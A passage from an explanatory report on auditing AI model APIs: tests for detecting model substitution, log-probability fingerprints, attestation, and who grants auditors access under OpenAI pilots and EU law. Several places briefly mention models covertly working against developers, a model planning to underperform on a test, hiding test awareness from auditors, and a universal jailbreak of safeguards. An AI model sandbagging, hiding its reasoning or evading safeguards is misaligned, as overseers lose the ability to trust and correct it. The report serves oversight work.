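More recent tests score each public answer using the model that the provider claims to run. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one public answer per prompt with many answers from a local copy of the model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) measure how unlikely the tokens in each answer are under the claimed model. They adjust for the temperature setting, which makes all of a service's answers more or less unlikely, then count the answers that are still far outside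 the normal range. For one set of 200 short answers, they flagged the service if more than seven were outside that range.

The table shows how often this caught a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B, an open Chinese model, but used another model for some of its longer answers:

| Replacement | Share of answers replaced | 100 queries | 200 queries | 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Qwen release | 5% | 13% | 19% | 30% |
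| Previous Qwen release | 10% | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Previous Qwen release | 25% | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5% | 73% | 94% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The method detects some replacements less reliably than others. When the replacement was the previous Qwen release, accessed through its developer's own platform, Mei and colleagues detected it at most 7% of the time on longer answers.

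Honest services also choose different settings, such as penalties for repeating words, which can make the same model look like a different one. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of their calibration, they wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits. With the penalties included, no ordinary honest service had a false-alarm rate above 7%. Under this stricter standard, adapted versions of the two earlier tests never detected a 10% replacement with 200 short-answer queries. An auditor should not simply accept the provider's word on how much its settings vary, because the provider could claim a range wide enough to hide a substitute. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove a similar result for fairness audits.

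Mei and colleagues needed the weights of the claimed model, which outsiders do not have if the model is closed. With an auditor tier, Silva could instead submit public answers and receive the model's logits for each token. Logits for only the 20 most likely tokens would not be enough for longer answers. With that limit, the 69% in the table fell to 8%, because the evidence comes from tokens to which the claimed model assigns very low probability. The provider could allow full logits for this test alone.

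### Comparing log-probabilities and fingerprints

If both tiers return log-probabilities, the auditor can detect much smaller differences at lower cost. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the letter "x", asked for one token and averaged the log-probabilities over ten repetitions. This was enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. Given one altered and one unaltered copy of a model, their method gave the altered copy the higher difference score 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' test. Running their method every hour for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

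Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them. None of the providers they contacted explained a change. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, so a detected change warrants investigation but does not prove that a provider substituted a model. The method also needs log-probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models.

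The auditor can also use full lists of logits to identify the model's last layer. In the toy model described earlier, the three logits were always s, t and s + t. If fine-tuning changed the third to s + 1.1t, an input with s = 2 and t = 1 would give 2, 1 and 3.1, which breaks the old pattern. Real models have similar patterns, and Finlayson and colleagues propose using them as fingerprints. They found that one output from a small open model fitted the pattern of the version that produced it, but not those of versions saved earlier or later in training.

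The fingerprint helps an auditor work out why two tiers differ. If the logits differ but the fingerprint is the same, the provider may have added a hidden prompt on one tier. If the fingerprint differs too, the last layer has changed. But a matching fingerprint does not prove that the models are the same, because a provider could retrain every other layer and leave the last one unchanged.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should see this leak as a feature, because customers can use it to check for unannounced changes. They think the most serious drawback is that methods of copying a model that rely on full outputs become much cheaper. This drawback is substantial if every customer can use the same outputs. If the model's hidden dimension is 4,096, checking a fingerprint on the public tier also requires more than 4,096 values for a single prompt, and an interface that gives customers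 that many values lets them copy the last layer too.

A provider could instead give the public only the log-probability of each token the model chose, with no access to logit bias. Silva could then submit the public answer to the auditor tier and check whether each token gets nearly the same log-probability there. This would make the tiers much easier to compare, at least for models that answer without hidden reasoning. It would also give up little secrecy, because attacks that use only these log-probabilities are very expensive.

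### Binding both tiers to one model

The tests described so far look for differences, so a provider that hides them well enough can pass. Attestation identifies the model directly, but it has to cover the public tier too. If only auditors receive attestations, the provider can run the approved model on the machine that serves auditors and another model everywhere else. An auditor should therefore be able to request an attestation through an ordinary account and check that its hashes match those in the auditor attestation. The hashes must cover the filters, system prompt and settings as well as the weights.

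Running the whole public service in enclaves may be practical. Cai and colleagues measured how much an enclave slowed a model with eight billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip. The model produced about 3% fewer tokens per second when handling 64 requests at a time and 15% fewer when handling a single request. Larger models that run on several chips may slow down more.

A provider could also publish a commitment to its weights and prove that the committed model wrote a random sample of public answers. The 3/e rule applies again, so 300 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that used another model for 1% of answers. The 300 proofs would cost about $19 at the 6.4 cents per proof that Solberg reports. The auditor has to choose the sample after the provider has sent the answers, and the public's answers have to come from the whole-number version of the model that the proofs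 cover.

Without attestation or proofs, Silva cannot verify outputs that the public tier hides. She could show that both tiers give statistically similar answers, but two models can reach the same answers by different reasoning. A provider could train the auditor tier's model never to write "this looks like a test", and the public answers might not reveal it. Similarly, the credit model's public labels do not reveal the scale of its scores, so auditors cannot use them to confirm that the scores they see are the ones the lender uses to set interest rates.

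The provider could narrow this gap by sealing the hidden outputs and sending them with every public answer. Anthropic already sends customers encrypted reasoning. If Anthropic agreed to decrypt samples that Silva had collected through ordinary accounts, she could read reasoning that the company recorded before it knew an auditor would see it. Each sealed output would have to decrypt to only one text, or the provider could substitute a cleaner one later. For logits, the provider could send the public a hash of the full list combined with a secret random number, then reveal the list and the number to the auditor. Sealed outputs would show what the provider recorded at the time, but not that the model produced it.

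## Who decides which auditors qualify

After an auditor proves her identity, specifies the outputs she needs and signs a promise to protect them, someone still has to decide whether to give her access. The developer, a public authority or an independent body that accredits auditors could make that decision. Whoever decides also sets the criteria, hears complaints from applicants who fail them, and can later cancel an approval. An auditor who wants to keep her approval may therefore soften the findings in her report.

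### When the developer decides

Developers usually choose their own auditors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company invites outside experts to test its models, either to confirm its safety claims or to add evidence to them.

In September 2026 several companies promised outsiders deeper access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that company leaders called for pacing the development of the most advanced AI, with evaluators inside the companies as a first step. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with the same pledge on 12 September. Later that month OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. The principles include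 time to fix what assessors find before it is published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz quotes the terms for three of them, and Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will assess | What it may use |
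|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, saved versions from training, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the models' internal workings | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Saved versions from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
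| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Raw reasoning from a handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |

Transluce's agreement is the closest to what Silva wants. For six weeks from early December, its staff can read raw reasoning on OpenAI's premises, including reasoning from at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those criteria are sensible for vetting individuals, but OpenAI also chose the organisations. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

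Critics say the access falls far short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. These limits matter less for an audit of outputs, because Silva can look for deliberate underperformance in raw reasoning without reading staff messages.

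### What the chosen auditors may publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the text first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It can tell the public if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

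Suppose Silva worked under these terms and found that an internal-only model's output included a plan to underperform on a test. She could report this to the committee, but the public would learn of the problem only if she also found it in a released model or if OpenAI chose to disclose it.

Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its working conditions as essential to the deal.

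In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but readers cannot judge it without seeing what Anthropic removed.

METR depended on Anthropic for access but still published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. So at least an auditor with METR's reputation can publish unwelcome conclusions about a developer that controls its access, though a small firm with one large client might find that harder.

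### Appeals inside the company

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee. Transluce will also publicly report which requests OpenAI declined.

The committee has some independence from management. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model's release and that the company did not push back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger non-profit control of OpenAI, quotes this testimony but still sees warning signs that the non-profit is not overseeing the company as independently as it should.

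*OpenAI Report Card*, another critical source, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Kolter, the committee's chair, is one of the two who do not. He therefore has no duty to the company's investors when deciding a dispute, but most of the directors above the committee do.

This appeal route is for assessors who already have an agreement. An organisation that OpenAI never invited has no contract to appeal under.

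A developer can also narrow an assessor's access without cancelling it. By early December, Apollo Research and OpenAI were publicly disputing what Apollo's team of six could examine. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training." Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company intended to give, and that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued.

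The published terms do not settle who is right, because Apollo gets "selected" models and "relevant" training data under them, with no statement of how many models, how much data or who selects them. Nightingale argues that the access offered is too narrow to test the claims Apollo set out to assess. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Silva could avoid a similar dispute if her contract listed the exact model versions, output fields and number of queries.

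### Staff who talk to auditors

Auditors often learn what to ask for from employees, who know which records exist. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Employees have recent reason to be careful. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the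 dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. Either way, staff who are unsure what they may tell an auditor are likely to tell her less. A written rule on what employees may discuss with approved auditors would help both sides.

### The developer's incentives

A developer benefits from an auditor's approval only if outsiders believe it, which is a reason to choose respected auditors. Mowshowitz calls all four of OpenAI's choices good. But a bad finding also hurts the developer, which can decline to renew an auditor's agreement without saying why.

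Auditors can also have financial ties to the developer. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce still depends on OpenAI's goodwill, because the two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work can make a model safer, but it gives the public little assurance.

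### When a public authority decides

The European Union can demand access by law. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the documents its developer provides are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a danger of large-scale harm). The Commission can request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request has to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

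The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. They must have expertise in AI, be independent of every AI provider, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Silva might fail the independence test if her firm also does paid testing for developers. The rule excludes people with an interest in the result, but many people who know how to test large models learned to do so at AI companies or under contract to them.

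A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Act gives a rejected expert no comparable procedure.

Companies can voluntarily sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or an early search finds nobody suitable. A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the risk and in testing, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets.

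The code calls for "appropriate" access, which depends on the risk and the kind of test. The three access levels for dangerous-capability tests described earlier are one attempt to define "appropriate". Until the Commission or a court defines it, the developer decides first, and an evaluator who disagrees has to persuade the developer.

The code is more specific about access after a model's release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, the raw reasoning of those versions if available, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for judging applications, and both the criteria and the number of evaluators may differ for each kind of access. The code therefore already allows something close to an auditor tier for raw reasoning.

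### A working example from social media

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators already decide which researchers get access to large online platforms' internal data. The article covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher can apply to a national regulator, but the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland.

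Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must also show that they need the data for research on systemic risks in the EU and can keep it secure. They must promise to publish their results free of charge.

The platform has 15 days to object, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger its service's security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide the data or suggest other data that would serve the purpose. The regulator decides, so the platform cannot veto a request.

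If an AI law copied this procedure, a university researcher could apply for the raw reasoning of one named model. The developer might offer summaries instead, objecting that rivals could train on the full text. The regulator might then order access to the full text in a supervised room. Silva could not apply through her own firm, because it sells its services.

The regulator can also end the access of a researcher who no longer meets the conditions, but only after giving them a chance to respond. This protects researchers better than a contract that lets the developer cancel at will. For an output tier, though, the provider would need the power to suspend a login as soon as it suspects a leak, without waiting for the hearing.

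Article 40 also shows that a public system can be slow. The Act began applying to the largest platforms in August 2023, but researchers could not use the full procedure for requesting internal data until October 2025. That would be a long delay for auditors of AI models, which developers often replace within months.

### What public authorities can get wrong

Even an expert authority needs to be able to run its tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks, in six hours. OpenAI said it fixed the problem and its own outside testers confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for it. Log-probabilities would not have solved this, because the institute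 needed the final version early enough to test it.

According to Faisal, OpenAI argues that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. This argument serves the company's interests, since it would rather host assessors than submit to public oversight. The British case suggests that a government can hire experts and still not have enough access to the models.

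A regulator who approves an auditor may take the blame if that auditor leaks a model's logits, but nobody is likely to blame the regulator for a fault that a rejected auditor would have found. Cautious officials will therefore tend to reject too many applicants. A government that uses a model, or wants its national companies to succeed, may also prefer auditors who avoid awkward questions. Publishing the reasons for each refusal and allowing appeals to a court would limit both problems, though the model could easily be retired before the court rules.

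### Who picks and pays the auditor

In the United States, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire external auditors under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December each company agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to adopt minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

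The companies hire the auditors, and the list of commitments includes no qualifications for them. Each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, and should already have hired its auditor by then. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its November pilot as part of meeting its commitments under the accord.

Financial auditing divides these jobs differently. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act created a board that registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects their work and can revoke their registration. A firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court. A public company still chooses and pays its auditor, but it must do so through a committee of independent directors rather than the managers whose accounts are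 under review.

An accrediting body for AI auditors could work similarly. It would check Silva's competence, her firm's security and the firm's other clients once, and every developer would accept the result. A developer could choose among accredited auditors but could not invent a requirement to exclude one. If Silva leaked raw reasoning, she would lose access to every developer's models, a much larger penalty than losing one contract.

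Developers could still choose the most lenient accredited firm. The Digital Services Act has rules to limit this for the yearly audits that large platforms must commission. An auditor may not sell the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after the audit. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

A stronger remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, some factories received a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, whose readings other engineers sometimes checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely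 that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. A chimney reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about a model's intentions. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that professional standards are enough when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

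### Who audits the auditors

Someone has to check that auditors do good work, and the people who know most about auditing often sell audits. Apollo Research argues in its principles that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence. Apollo would earn more from a system that required deep evaluations, though that isn't evidence that it is wrong. A body run by established evaluators could also set standards that fit their own methods and are too expensive for newcomers to meet.

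The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. This documentation helps readers see whether the developer restricted the auditor, but a well-documented audit can still contain mistakes.

Repeating part of an audit would test the auditor more directly. If the provider gave Silva raw reasoning on 1,000 tasks, a second auditor could read the reasoning on 50 of them without knowing her conclusions. This works only if someone has kept the reasoning, perhaps as an encrypted copy whose key the accrediting body holds.

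### The case for admitting more people

A system that admits only a few large firms will miss faults that other people would notice. Practical conditions can exclude smaller groups even without a rule against them. In OpenAI's pilot, Transluce's staff have to work on site for six weeks, which protects OpenAI's secrets, and they receive no payment from OpenAI, which protects their independence. A university group in Nairobi would need a grant and visas to accept the same terms. An auditor tier with a remote login would suit such a group better, provided that the developer offers its service in that country and the group can meet the security requirements.

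Some researchers have asked for legal protection instead of special access. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI models, and hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers test in good faith and disclose problems responsibly. To distinguish researchers from attackers, a university or another independent body could approve applicants in advance, or review suspensions on appeal.

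Signatories to the EU's code of practice similarly agree not to retaliate against outside evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or endangering public safety. A signatory can delay publication for at most 30 business days, unless disclosure would materially increase a systemic risk.

A safe harbour protects researchers who use the public tier but gives them no additional outputs. The public outputs are enough for fairness audits based on labels and for many tests of ability, so these researchers can do useful work without giving more people access to logits or raw reasoning.

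### The case for a short list

Each additional auditor adds less to the chance of finding a fault than the one before, while the risk of a leak keeps growing. Suppose, as before, that each auditor has a 1% chance per year of leaking the detailed outputs, and also a 30% chance of finding a particular fault. If all n auditors are independent, the same kind of formula applies to both:

chance that at least one finds the fault = 1 − 0.7^n

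| Auditors | At least one finds the fault | At least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 76% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 97% | 9.6% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 39.5% |

The tenth auditor adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of finding the fault and 0.9 to the chance of a leak. The eleventh adds about 0.8 and 0.9, respectively. If a missed fault and a leak are equally harmful, the provider should stop at ten.

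A leaked model and a missed fault are seldom equally harmful. If a credit model's weights leak, the lender loses some revenue, whereas a missed fault could deny loans to thousands of people. If a language model can help with a cyberattack, a leaked copy might do more harm than a fault found late. The two percentages are also only assumptions.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Ten auditors who trained at the same few companies and use the same methods may all miss the same fault. If a model gives dangerous medical advice only in Swahili and none of the ten tests it in Swahili, they will all miss the problem. Adding one auditor who speaks Swahili would then help more than adding ten who don't. A provider that approves only a few auditors should therefore choose people who differ in language, field and method.

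Approving fewer auditors protects only against leaks through auditors. EconoTimes carried a headline about a Financial Times report that systems at Anthropic and OpenAI are highly vulnerable to hackers working for states. If such hackers can take logits or weights directly from the developer, excluding a small university group does little to stop them.

### What the rules promise about outputs

The rules on who qualifies say much more about people than about outputs. None of those described here guarantees an auditor log-probabilities or logits.

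| Rule or agreement | What it provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access through an API or other technical means, including source code | Which outputs the Commission asks for |
| EU code of practice | Raw reasoning for some outside evaluators after release, and "appropriate" access for evaluations | Whether a given test needs logits |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Internal data from large platforms | Everything about AI outputs, which the article was not written for |
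| OpenAI's agreement with Transluce | Raw reasoning from a handful of models | Further access, on request |
| OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research | Selected models, training checkpoints and records | How many, and which outputs |
| White House Accord | An external auditor for each company | What the auditor may see |

The EU code and Transluce's agreement both include raw reasoning, probably because safety evaluators have asked for it most often. Log-probabilities, which are needed to measure perplexity, for example, have to be requested separately. The Commission could demand them under Article 92, but an independent auditor such as Silva would have to negotiate with the developer.
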